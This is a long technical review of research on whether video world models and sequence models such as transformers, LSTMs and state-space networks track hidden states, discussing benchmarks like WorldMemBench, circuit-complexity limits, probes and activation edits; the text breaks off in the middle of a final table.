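An ordinary video model generates events and renders the camera's view of them in a single process. *LiveWorld* (Duan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. The system stores the still background as a three-dimensional cloud of points. When it detects a person, an animal or another active object, it places a fixed virtual camera there, called a monitor. While the main camera is pointed elsewhere, the system keeps generating video from the monitor's position, guided by a text description of what should happen. When the main camera returns, the system projects the background and the updated object into the new view, and the video model renders the final picture from this projection.

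Duan and colleagues tested LiveWorld on 400 sequences, using yes-or-no questions to check whether the events followed their scripts. When the camera first returned to its original position, LiveWorld scored 59.1 percent and the best competing model 20.1 percent. Without the part that advances unseen objects, LiveWorld's score fell to 18.5 percent while its background accuracy hardly changed, so retaining the background was not enough to continue the event.

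The evaluation favours LiveWorld in some ways. The monitors receive text describing the actions that the questions are about, and another measure compares the objects' positions with the monitors' own predictions. In WRBench, which a different team ran, LiveWorld produced returns that could be judged in 39.6 percent of videos, but its state score was only 0.600. The 14-billion-parameter Wan-Fun 2.1, from the same model family as LiveWorld's underlying video model, scored 0.621.

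Choi and colleagues tried a related remedy, in which the model generates a panoramic video of the surroundings alongside the ordinary view. In the simulated traffic, adding the panorama raised the score for correct unseen motion from 0.387 to 0.531 but lowered the score for objects leaving and returning from 0.674 to 0.580.

In both systems, hidden events continue because a second view still shows them. This is a sensible way to build a simulator, but as with the private notes in Hangman, it provides little evidence that the network can carry the state without that view.

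### Newer models

*WorldMemBench* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) tested nine models, some released that summer, on 200 still scenes and 60 events. An event scored zero if it did not visibly begin before the camera turned away. The table shows five of the models, scored from 0 to 1.

| Model | Appearance of still objects | Events started | Score on started events | Overall event score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
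| HY-WorldPlay | 0.879 | 19 of 60 | 0.928 | 0.294 |
| LingBot-World | 0.448 | 56 of 60 | 0.866 | 0.808 |
| LingBot-World-v2 | 0.564 | 53 of 60 | 0.788 | 0.696 |
| Evoke | 0.710 | 49 of 60 | 0.865 | 0.706 |
| Matrix-Game 3.5 | 0.471 | 23 of 60 | 0.625 | 0.240 |

HY-WorldPlay was the best of the nine models on all seven measures of static memory, but it started fewer than a third of the events. On the 19 events it did start, it had the highest score. Its low overall score therefore shows that it strongly tends to keep scenes still, not necessarily that it cannot continue an event once it has begun. However, those 19 events may have been easier than the rest.

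LingBot-World's score of 0.808 on WorldMemBench is hard to reconcile with its result on STEVO-Bench, where events progressed in only 3.4 percent of its videos. The benchmarks use different events and judges, but the scores may also differ because Zhou and colleagues checked only the still scenes for whether the camera had turned away and returned. LingBot-World turned the camera at least 30 degrees away in 98.6 percent of tests of still surroundings, but it hid the event in only 35.6 percent of STEVO-Bench tasks. If the camera also stayed on the event in WorldMemBench, the model's score there includes events that were visible throughout.

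Zhou and colleagues also varied how much of its earlier video LingBot-World-v2 could use. The model scored 0.667 on whether the event had progressed by the time the camera returned, both with the whole history and with only the opening frames and a short stretch of recent video. The score rose to 0.725 when the system replaced some of the recent video with earlier frames showing the same part of the scene. The equal scores could mean that the recent frames carried information about the event's progress, or that the opening frames and the prompt were enough for the model to work out how the event should end.

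## Why standard transformers may fail these tests

Nascimento and colleagues did not test standard transformers, but the chat models that contradicted themselves about a secret word were transformers. Such failures have three possible explanations. The test may require a state vector that a transformer doesn't have, in which case a different test should fix the failure. Training may not encourage the model to form a compact state, in which case different training should fix it. Or the model may have too few layers to update a state many times, in which case adding layers should fix it.

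### Versions of the tests that a transformer can take

World Machine's output vector at one step is its input at the next, so a tester can save that vector and feed it back in later. A standard transformer takes tokens as input. Its last-layer vector gives the probabilities of the next token, and only the token chosen from them is fed back in. If a tester fed in the last-layer vector instead, the model would be getting a kind of input it was never trained on, so a failure would be weak evidence that it hadn't learned the latent state.

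Attention can add information from everything before a token to the vectors that the transformer computes for it. Nascimento and colleagues' objection that a single token holds too little information is therefore true of the token as it arrives, but not necessarily of those vectors. A tester can build a fair version of each test from the key-value cache and from *absence tokens*, which mark a step without an observation.

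| Test | Version for a standard transformer | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| State reuse | Keep the cache and ask a question after the encoding is finished | Retrieval from the encoded history |
| Open-loop prediction, written | Keep the cache and let the model generate every step | Advancing the process with its own outputs as notes |
| Open-loop prediction, silent | Keep the cache, supply absence tokens and score only the last step | Computing a later state inside the layers |
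| Single-state continuation | Delete the cache entries of all but the last token | Whether the newest entries summarise the history |
| Masked input | Replace some observations with absence tokens | Bridging gaps with access to everything earlier |

The two open-loop versions can give different results because a transformer can refer back to the tokens it generates. If it generates positions of the rotating point, any two successive outputs determine the whole state, and attention can retrieve them. With absence tokens, the model must instead compute the later position within its layers. It must also have received absence tokens in training, like any model in a masking test.

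Single-state continuation is harder to make fair, because "one state" can mean the last-layer vector or the cache entries for one token. In a transformer with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the cache can hold 262,144 numbers per token, 64 times as many as the vector. The cache also never contains the last layer's output, because each layer computes its keys and values from the output of the layer below. If a transformer finishes computing the state only in its last layer, it isn't available to later tokens, and the last layer affects them only through the token that the model outputs.

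A tester should therefore run two versions. The first keeps only the last token's cache entries, after the model has had some extra training with shortened caches so that it has already been trained on similar cuts. The second trains a small network, similar to the latent model in NextLat, to continue from the last-layer vector.

### No pressure to compress

Teoh and colleagues argue that because attention can look up any earlier token, nothing pushes a transformer to compress the history or learn one consistent update rule. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) makes the same argument and adds the NextLat loss during training to encourage both. Transformers can sometimes learn belief states without such a loss, as *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* reports.

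An experiment in *The Belief State Transformer* supports the incentive explanation. When the researchers stopped training the model to predict previous tokens, it went back to guessing among the paths in the graph task.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked for a running state in pretrained language models. Each of their texts lists the contents of seven boxes, describes objects being added, removed or moved, and ends with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". If CodeLlama-13B had kept an up-to-date record of every box, probes on the last token should have located every object. For objects mentioned in the text, these probes were right less than 30 percent of the time, with chance at about 12 percent. Probes that only had to tell whether an object was in the box named at the end were right nearly 90 percent of the time, with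 chance at 50 percent.

The model apparently gathered the relevant facts only after the text named a box. It also did not work through the changes layer by layer, since the box's earlier contents were not easier to read from earlier layers. The probes were linear, so they could have missed a state stored in a more complicated form.

Gathering facts late can cause errors when an object is removed from a box. The models mark the object as an unlikely answer, but the mark applies to every box instead of only the one it was removed from. Tang and colleagues used this to predict errors that existing tests had missed, and then found them. They suspect that the task discourages models from keeping a running state, because every instruction names the objects it changes and the model can look them up.

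### Learning each length separately

A model with one reusable update rule can apply it 5 times or 30 times. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) measured whether learning to track a state over sequences of one length helps with other lengths. The task is to add numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. If the divisor is 5, the sequence 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 gives the running remainders 2, 3, 3, 1, 0.

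In more than 190,000 training runs, they searched for the smallest training set from which each network could learn the task. The transformer had six layers, and the two recurrent networks had one layer each. One recurrent network was an LSTM, which uses gates to control what it keeps. The other was a dense state-space model, which multiplies its state by a matrix that depends on the input. The table gives the number of training sequences each network needed for remainders after division by 5, with mixed lengths of 2 to 20 numbers.

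| What the network must output | Transformer | LSTM | Dense state-space model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final sum only | Not learned | Not learned | 1,000 |
| All running sums, after the whole input | 1,700 | 68,100 | Not learned |
| The running sum at each input | 2 million | 80 | 10 |

The transformer did best when it could write out the running sums and use each one to compute the next. The LSTM needed 40 times as much data in this format, probably because it had to recall the whole input from a single vector. Testing only one format would have made one of the architectures look very poor at the task, depending on which format was used.

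To measure how much learning carries over between lengths, Ebrahimi and colleagues defined a *sharing factor*:

$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L} N_n}{N_{\text{joint}}}.$$

Here $N_n$ is the number of sequences needed to learn length $n$ alone, and $N_{\text{joint}}$ is the number needed to learn all lengths up to $L$ together. If a model uses one rule for every length, learning the lengths together takes far fewer sequences than learning each one separately, so $\kappa$ is well above 1. For lengths up to 10, the LSTM had a $\kappa$ of 21 when it received only final sums, and the dense state-space model had 35. The transformer's $\kappa$ was between 0.28 and 1.12 across the three formats. At 0.28, training a separate model for each length would take less data than training one model for all of them.

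At longer lengths, too, the transformer needed more data to learn the lengths together than separately. When it wrote out its running sums, about 30 sequences were enough to learn length 5, 10 or 20 alone. At that rate, learning each length from 2 to 20 separately would take about 600 sequences in total, but learning them together took 1,700.

Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that transformers learn separate solutions for different lengths. The inference is reasonable, but they measured how much data the models needed, not the solutions themselves. The transformer's representation of position may explain part of the result. The model is based on GPT-2, which learns a separate vector for each position, and the written sums start at a different position for every length. All the transformers also scored close to chance at twice the training length, but this would be a weak test of whether they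 had learned a general rule if the position vectors beyond the training length were untrained.

An earlier paper, *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs* (Hu, Liu and Jin, 2024), helps separate the effects of training from those of depth. It compares transformers of one to seven layers with a single-layer recurrent network on hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes at random and produces the observations. The networks trained on 5 million sequences of 120 steps. The recurrent network learned faster than the transformers and was at least as accurate on every task.

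In one task, each observation moved the hidden state around a cycle, and the training data gave the true state at every step. The sequence length that transformers could track grew roughly exponentially with the number of layers. A harder version kept the same movement but rarely revealed the state in training, and transformers with up to seven layers failed even on short sequences. The same depth had been enough when the data gave the state at every step, so a lack of layers can't explain the failure. The recurrent network learned the harder version from the same data, so its architecture must have made up for the sparse signal.

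### Running out of layers

Mozer and colleagues argue that the flow of information in a transformer also limits state tracking. Each layer can use only what lower layers have computed for the current and earlier tokens. If each new state depends on the previous one, the transformer must compute the new state at least one layer above the previous one. A transformer that updates its state one step at a time therefore eventually runs out of layers.

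Mozer and colleagues give the everyday example of a man who takes his fishing pole and drives to the bank. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash interpreted this as a river bank, then answered that he would very likely find an ATM there. They attribute such errors to depth, because the model identifies the river bank only in its upper layers, and its lower layers have to process later words without that information. Newer models make this mistake much less often.

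Many updates can be combined in parallel instead of applied one at a time. The *parity* of a string of bits is 1 if it contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. For the string 10110100, a step-by-step method needs eight updates. A transformer can instead find the parity of each pair in its first layer (1, 0, 1, 0), combine neighbouring pairs in the second (1, 1), and get the answer, 0, in the third. This takes $\log_2 n$ layers for $n$ bits, or about 20 layers for a million bits.

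Parity is easier still because the order of the bits doesn't matter. A transformer can count the ones and check whether the count is odd in a fixed number of layers. The training signal, rather than a lack of layers, kept Ebrahimi and colleagues' six-layer transformer from learning parity for up to 20 bits when it was trained on final answers alone. The same network learned it from 2,000 sequences when training supplied the running parity at every bit.

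Order matters when the task is to rearrange objects. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two objects and then the last two gives BCA, while the opposite order gives CAB, so counting the swaps is not enough. But a transformer can still combine swaps in groups. Suppose it gets four swaps that alternate between these two, starting with the first two objects. Applied one at a time, they give BAC, BCA, CBA and CAB. The first layer can instead combine each pair of swaps into a single change, "move the first object to the end", and the second layer can combine those two changes into one that turns ABC into CAB. With this method, two layers are enough for four swaps, and seven are enough for 100.

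### What the complexity results prove

The grouping method needs more layers as the sequence gets longer, but a trained transformer has a fixed number. Whether another method could work with a fixed number of layers is a question in circuit complexity. Fixed-depth transformers with limited numerical precision can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰, which contains the problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size whose gates check whether enough of their inputs are on. Tracking the order of five objects is among the hardest problems in a class called NC¹, where circuit depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length.

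If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, as researchers widely believe but have not proved, no fixed-depth transformer can track five objects through sequences of every length. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) therefore says that transformers "probably cannot" recognise such sequences. It compares them to phrases like "the child of the enemy of Ann", where each step changes who the phrase is about. The limit does not apply to three objects, which a fixed number of layers can track in theory.

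Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a transformer can recognise any *regular language* (a set of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise) if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. Their construction repeats a fixed block of layers more times for longer inputs. Under the same conjecture, making the layers wider instead of adding more would require the width to grow faster than any power of the length.

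The construction guarantees that a transformer with 32 layers can handle sequences of length up to 107, and one with 80 layers up to about 440,000. So the theory gives no reason to expect a large language model to fail after a dozen updates. But the construction only shows that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also trained transformers on hard regular languages, and the depth the transformers needed closely matched the theory. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) suggests, based on this result, that successful training may also require logarithmic depth.

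### What trained transformers learn

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, examined transformers that had succeeded. They trained language models, mainly Pythia-160M, on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects to predict the correct order after every step. They then ran each model on two sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement, and copied activations from one run into the other to locate the information about that first step at each layer.

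The information moved towards the end of the sequence in jumps that roughly doubled in length from layer to layer, as expected if the models used the grouping method, which is called an *associative scan*. Some models also used a shortcut. Every rearrangement is equivalent to either an even or an odd number of swaps, and these models first computed whether the total was even or odd, which rules out half the possible orders. They then used something like a scan to find the correct order among those left. Li and colleagues found no model that simulated the sequence step by step. Accuracy was perfect up to the training length and fell steeply beyond it, usually sooner in models that used the shortcut.

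In the ideal scan, the vector at position $t$ after $l$ layers describes the combined effect of the last $2^l$ rearrangements:

$$h_{t,l} = h_{t-2^{l-1},\,l-1}\; h_{t,\,l-1}.$$

To process token $t+1$, the first layer needs the cache entry at $t$, the second needs the one at $t-1$, the third at $t-3$ and the fourth at $t-7$. A sequence of 100 requires seven layers, and the seventh needs the entry at $t-63$. So in single-state continuation, where the tester deletes everything except the newest token's cache entries, the model will fail at the next step, even though it gave the right order at every step before. Its truncation curve will stay bad until the tester keeps 64 tokens.

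A small network that continues from the last-layer vector will pass, because the model outputs the current order from that vector, and applying the next rearrangement requires only that order. Such a transformer stores the state, but it calculates each new state from the record of changes rather than from the previous state.

### Writing the state down and looping the layers

A transformer can get past its depth limit by writing out intermediate steps. Each word it generates carries a result from the last layer back to the first, so the number of sequential steps can grow with the length of the text. Hu and colleagues got a similar effect by feeding a transformer's output back in every eight steps during training. Models with three and four layers, which had failed well before 60 steps, could then track a state for 60 steps.

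Merrill and Sabharwal prove that the number of written steps must grow faster than the logarithm of the input length, so writing them is less efficient than adding depth. Mozer and colleagues object that writing steps also fills the context with facts that people keep track of without effort. Most importantly for a tester, written steps change what the test measures. As with the private notes in Hangman, a pass shows that the model and its text can track a state together.

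Looped transformers add depth without generating text by running the same layers several times. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained them to track five coloured balls through 2 to 10 swaps, using one loop per swap. The table gives the percentage of longer sequences for which the models got all five balls right.

| Model | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
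|---|---|---|
| One layer, looped | 90.6 | 4.6 |
| Seven separate layers | 28.1 | 0.0 |
| Four wider layers, looped | 99.4 | 35.1 |
| Twelve wider layers, separate | 38.1 | 0.0 |

With 40 to 80 swaps, even the best looped models were near chance. They ran 40 to 80 loops on these sequences, so they had not run out of depth. Extra loops at test time helped somewhat but did not prevent the failure.

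The format of the input mattered as much as the looping. The models in the table received each swap as a single token, with no position signal. Adding the usual position signal reduced the one-layer looped model's score on 11 to 19 swaps from 90.6 to 18.0 percent. Spelling out each swap in several tokens as well reduced it to 0.3 percent, even though the model was perfect on the training lengths. A tester who tried only that last version would have concluded that looping doesn't help. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) proves that logarithmic depth and extra blank tokens are enough for languages with nested structure, but it also found only modest benefits from looping in practice.

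### Recurrence alone is not enough

A looped transformer repeats its layers on the whole input, whereas a recurrent network adds a round of computation at every time step, which removes the depth limit. Many recent recurrent models still track states badly. State-space models such as Mamba update their state with a rule of the form

$$h_t = A(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + b(x_t),$$

where the input sets $A$ and $b$, and the old state has no influence on them. Such a rule is called *affine*. It is popular because training can process the whole sequence in parallel.

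*Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) proves that an affine rule which preserves the states exactly can't correct errors in the directions that separate them. For example, a model can track parity with a state that is +1 when the number of 1s so far is even and −1 when it is odd. A 1 in the input flips the sign, and a 0 leaves the state alone. If an error turns +1 into 0.9, later inputs only flip the sign, so the error remains and further errors add to it. Shrinking the state by 1 percent per step would reduce the error, but it would also shrink the difference between even and odd, to 37 percent of its original size after 100 steps.

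A nonlinear rule can treat the two states differently. If an input of 0 replaces $h$ with $\tanh(3h)$, states near 0.995 and −0.995 stay where they are, and a state of 0.9 moves to 0.991 in one step, so small errors disappear before they can add up.

Chung and colleagues trained networks on sequences of up to 60 steps and tested them on up to 1,000. The table gives the longest tested length at which two-layer networks were at least 90 percent accurate.

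| Model | Update rule | Parity | Sums with remainders of 6 | Order of three objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Affine | 60 | 60 | Not learned |
| Mamba-3 | Affine | 300 | 100 | 60 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Affine | 1,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Token-gated network | Affine | 700 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Simple tanh network | Nonlinear | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The token-gated network's result of 1,000 shows that an affine model can last a long time if its errors are small enough. The theorem allows such a model to start but limits how long it can continue. Ebrahimi and colleagues' dense state-space model is also affine and learned quickly, but its sequences had at most 30 steps. A short open-loop test would therefore hide this weakness.

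### A maze with three kinds of memory

The *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets*, a benchmark from September 2026, compare ways of giving a transformer a place to store a state. In the main test, the model receives a small maze drawn in text characters and a list of moves, and must predict the final position. It receives no intermediate positions, so this is open-loop prediction with known actions. Some mazes contain rivers that carry the player along. The test mazes do not appear in training.

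Potapov (2026), in *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets*, tested a plain transformer and one with extra memory cells that have no set arrangement. A third model arranges its memory as a grid, fills it from the drawing and updates it after each move. When answering, one version of this model can also look back at the text, while the other can use only the final grid. The table gives the share of exactly correct positions.

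| Maze and number of moves | Plain | Extra memory cells | Grid and text | Grid only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 with keys, 4 moves | 0.979 | 0.975 | 0.978 | 1.000 |
| 4×4 with keys, 2 moves | 0.951 | 0.886 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| 3×4 with rivers, 2 moves | 0.881 | 0.868 | 0.905 | 0.973 |

Potapov concludes that a memory shaped like the maze helps and that additional memory alone does not. The two grid columns suggest that removing the model's access to the text was another cause of the improvement. With access, the grid model was no better than the plain transformer on the smallest maze and only slightly better on the other two. Most of the improvement came when the model lost access and had to store everything it needed in the grid, as the incentive explanation predicts. Potapov did not test the unarranged memory cells without access to the text, so the benchmark can't show how much of the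 improvement came from the grid's shape and how much from removing access.

Limited depth is unlikely to explain the plain transformer's errors here, since two moves are few for a five-layer model. Much of the error was already present after a single move, so the model had not fully learned the river's effect. Its best one-move accuracy on the river mazes was 0.956. Two independent moves at that rate would give 0.913, and its actual two-move accuracy was 0.881. Potapov also did not match the models' sizes or include a recurrent network.

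### Which failures belong to what

Some failures are caused by the design of the test. A standard transformer can't take its last-layer vector as input, and a transformer that uses an associative scan will fail once the tester cuts its cache to one token, however well it tracks the state. The second failure shows that the older cache entries are necessary, which is useful to a developer who wants to save memory, but it isn't evidence that the model lacks a state.

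If a network fails a test but succeeds when its training targets are changed, the training was responsible for the failure. This happened with parity learned from final answers and with the graph task in *The Belief State Transformer*. The maze results also suggest that training is responsible, although that change was to what the model could look up, not to its targets. A recurrent network often succeeds with the original targets, so the architecture affects how much help a model needs from training.

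The architecture's limits concern long sequences. A fixed-depth transformer that writes no intermediate steps probably can't track order-dependent changes indefinitely, and an exact affine model can't correct its drift. The 32-layer construction covers 107 steps, so depth alone is a poor explanation for failures after a few updates, such as ChatGPT's contradictions between the fourth and seventh turns of Bulls and Cows.

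To find out which explanation applies, a tester can first restore the full cache, then train the same network with the true state as a target at every step, and then add layers. The change that removes the failure identifies its main cause. If the tester can't retrain a commercial model, they can only change the test and let the model write more. If the failure persists after both changes, the cause could still be either training or depth.

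## Checking the result against the model's internals

When a model fails a test that withholds input, its outputs alone don't show whether it lacked the state or used it badly. A model can also score well without having learned the state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a simplified Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that knows nothing about the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move on more than 99 percent of boards, because few boards have a full column.

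*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) describes an agent that earned only 41 percent of the best possible reward, although a probe could read the state from its activations.

To check more than the score, a tester can read the state with a probe, edit it, compare histories that lead to the same state, or train the model on a new task that depends on the state.

### Probes and their controls

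A probe's accuracy needs reference scores, just as a forecast does. If one state occurs 60 percent of the time, a probe that always names it is right 60 percent of the time. An accuracy of 80 percent is then only halfway from this *majority-class* score to perfect. Allchin reports this fraction as the probe's *recovery*:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{majority-class accuracy}}{1 - \text{majority-class accuracy}}.$$

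Another baseline is an untrained network with the same architecture. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (X, 2026) trained small transformers on symbols from a process with four hidden states. In the version where the symbols revealed most about the state, a linear probe recovered the correct belief state with an $R^2$ of 0.925. But a probe on an untrained network did almost as well. The average divergence from the correct belief (lower is better) was 0.029 for the trained network, 0.032 for the untrained one, and 0.027 for a probe that received only the last four symbols. Recent symbols nearly determined the belief, and even an untrained network preserves some information about those symbols.

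A flexible probe can also learn to compute the state by itself. A tester can check for this with a *control task*, which replaces the true state with a fixed random label for each distinct input. A probe that predicts these labels well is probably memorising inputs, so its score on the real task is weak evidence about what the network has learned.

### Belief states in transformers

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* gives the best-known evidence that transformers store belief states. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict symbols from a process with three hidden states. A belief about the current state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The beliefs after all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

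A linear map from the transformer's last-layer vector to the triangle reproduced this fractal. The map also worked on the 80 percent of inputs not used to fit it, and its error fell as the transformer trained. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs across inputs before fitting the map, it sent every input to the middle of the triangle.

For this process, beliefs that are far apart also give different predictions for the next symbol, so the fractal might only reflect the next-symbol probabilities. A second process makes it possible to test this, because many of its 36 belief states predict the same next bit. It produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between the true beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-bit predictions. The transformer therefore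 distinguished beliefs that predict the same next bit but different later ones. Copies of the bits alone would not explain this, because no weighted sum of two bits equals 1 when they differ and 0 when they match.

The second result appeared only when the map received the vectors from all layers together, so a tester who probed one layer at a time would have missed it. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the transformer updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. It may instead compute each belief anew from the history, as transformers that use an associative scan do.

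*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) extends the finding to sequences that several hidden processes produce together. According to Jerpelea, transformers trained on these sequences learn a separate belief about each process and represent these beliefs in nearly perpendicular directions.

Jerpelea's own experiment used ordinary text with a hidden variable planted in it. The model had a small advantage over the control model, except in the part of each document before the variable first changed. We would expect this if the advantage came from knowing the variable's movements, because that knowledge is useless until the first change.

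The eight values of the variable also formed a ring in the activations. Averaging the activations for each value can produce a ring by accident, because the activations keep traces of the previous value for a few tokens, and that value is always a neighbour on the ring. Jerpelea therefore used only tokens from before the first change. The true order still fitted a circle better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders, and this happened only in the model trained on ring-shaped movements.

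### Editing the state

A probe can read information that has no effect on the output. An intervention tests for an effect by replacing the stored state with another one and comparing the new output with the output expected from the true process in that state.

In the four-state experiment, X grouped the transformers' activations into four clusters and matched each cluster to a hidden state. X then replaced the activation at one position with a cluster's average. The table gives the divergence between the resulting prediction and the true symbol probabilities for the state matched to that cluster.

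| How much symbols reveal about the state | No edit | Average for the intended state | Average for a wrong state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much | 0.785 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
| Some | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.394 |
| Little | 0.039 | 0.022 | 0.023 |

In the last row, the edit reduces the error by more than 40 percent, but inserting the wrong state reduces it almost as much. Without the wrong-state control, a tester would have counted the edit as a success.

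It also matters where the vector is edited. X appears to have edited it after the last of the two layers, where it determines the next prediction but can't affect the processing of later tokens. Such an edit can show that the model uses a state for its current output, but not that it carries the state forward. To test whether it does, the tester has to edit the vector at an earlier layer and check predictions several steps later.

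The size of the change in a model's prediction is a stricter test than its direction. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) examines networks that infer a hidden cause with more than one visible effect. Changing the represented belief about the cause shifted the prediction of a not-yet-observed effect by the amount Bayes' rule gives.

Interventions on larger models have given less clear results. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. The hidden state is how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time.

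One study compared two versions of Gemma-2 9B, one trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant and the other on the users' true choices. The first matched the assistant's recommendation 84 percent of the time and the second 69 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Probes could read beliefs about the user from both versions, but more accurately from the first.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then mixed in activations typical of a strong preference, such as one for low prices. The recommendation should change when the assistant's would and otherwise stay the same. With both kinds of case weighted equally, the assistant-trained model was right 77 percent of the time and the choice-trained model 52 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Random edits of the same size had almost no effect. In the upper layers of the assistant-trained model, a probe could still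 read the belief, but editing it there no longer worked.

They interpret the 52 percent as a sign that the choice-trained model does not use its beliefs. That interpretation is too strong, because the model's score rose to 61 percent when they inserted the other model's activations. Its own activations may have been a poor guide to what a strong preference looks like. There is better evidence that the model doesn't fully use the information it has. When Tsvilodub and colleagues calculated the best flight directly from the beliefs that a probe read from the model, accuracy rose from 69 to 78 percent. For the assistant-trained model, the same calculation raised accuracy only from 84 to 86 percent.

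A failed edit is weak evidence that a model doesn't use a state. Editing one token in one layer had no effect in these experiments, and the successful edits covered 33 tokens and eight layers. A model can also have several copies of a state and use one that the tester left unchanged.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also blocked parts of the assistant-trained model's attention to find out how it forms its beliefs. Accuracy fell from 84 to 68 percent when the model could only gather the evidence from all rounds at once, and to 56 percent when it could only update its belief round by round. The model seems to rely more on gathering than on updating. However, it had never trained with blocked attention, so some of each drop may come from that unfamiliarity.

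### Different routes to the same place

Two histories that lead to the same state have the same possible futures. Vafa, Chen and colleagues turned this into two tests for processes with a finite number of states and fixed rules. The *compression* test takes two histories that reach the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The *distinction* test takes histories that reach different states and checks whether the model allows the continuations that tell them apart. These continuations may have to be long, because two different Connect-4 boards can have the same legal moves until a column fills up.

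Neither test requires access to the activations. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives every step a probability above 1 percent. This makes the compression test strict, because a pair of histories fails if a single turn has a probability of 1.1 percent after one and 0.9 percent after the other.

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to three transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections. Each sequence gives a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". The state is the taxi's current intersection together with its destination. One transformer was trained on shortest paths, one on shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths, and one on random walks. The tests also included detours, which replace the model's chosen turn with a random legal one. The results are given as percentages.

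| Measure | Shortest paths | Shortest paths, changed lengths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Probe finds the intersection | 91 | 92 | 99 |
| Same state, same continuations | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Distinguishing continuations found | 20 | 24 | 100 |
| Valid trips, detours at 10% of turns | 8 | 3 | 100 |
| Valid trips, detours at 75% of turns | 0 | 0 | 74 |

The probe found the right intersection for only 10 percent of inputs in an untrained network, so the trained models had learned to represent the taxi's location. But their continuations often depended on the route the taxi had taken to get there.

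Some of the low scores reflect the training data. A perfect predictor of shortest paths would assign almost no probability to a legal turn in the wrong direction, so it would also miss many of the distinguishing continuations. This explanation doesn't apply to the compression score of the model trained on shortest paths, because the shortest way from an intersection to a destination doesn't depend on the route taken so far.

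Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. The map contained streets with impossible orientations and others that would have to pass over neighbouring streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's own errors, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one. Occasional random errors by a model with the right map therefore could not alone explain the model's mistakes.

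Teoh and colleagues repeated the random-walk experiment with six passes through the data instead of one. They compared ordinary next-token training with NextLat, which also trains the model to predict its own next hidden vector, and with two methods that predict several future tokens. All four models made legal next turns 100 percent of the time.

| Training | Valid trips to new destinations | Same state, same continuations | Valid trips, detours at 75% of turns |
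|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Several tokens, separately | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Several tokens, jointly | 97.1% | 0.32 | 87% |
| NextLat | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% |

NextLat had the best compression score, but the results don't support using that score to predict how well a model handles detours. A model trained to predict several tokens separately handled detours as well as NextLat did, although its compression score was no better than that of ordinary training. Training a model to predict the tokens jointly halved the compression score without reducing its success with detours.

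A perfect score on both tests would not show that a model carries a compact state, because a transformer that recalculates the taxi's position from the complete list of directions would also pass. The tests are most useful for finding errors that an average over ordinary sequences hides. In the original study, GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle with three people, but it accepted the same further statements after two equivalent sets of clues only 21 percent of the time.

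### Learning a new task

If a model organises its inputs by state, it should need only a few examples to learn a new task that depends on the state. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea with an *inductive bias probe*, which fine-tunes the model on many small datasets and examines how the model generalises from each one.

In one of the processes tested, a token moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five positions. Each small fine-tuning dataset assigns a random label, 0 or 1, to every position. After fine-tuning, the model should give the same label to any two sequences that end at the same position (*respecting state*). Over many datasets, it should often give different labels to sequences that end at different positions (*distinguishing state*). Both measures are needed because a model that always outputs 0 respects state perfectly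 but never distinguishes it.

The table compares untrained networks with networks first trained to predict the next move, on the line and on the board game Othello. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Network | Line: respects | Line: distinguishes | Othello: respects | Othello: distinguishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
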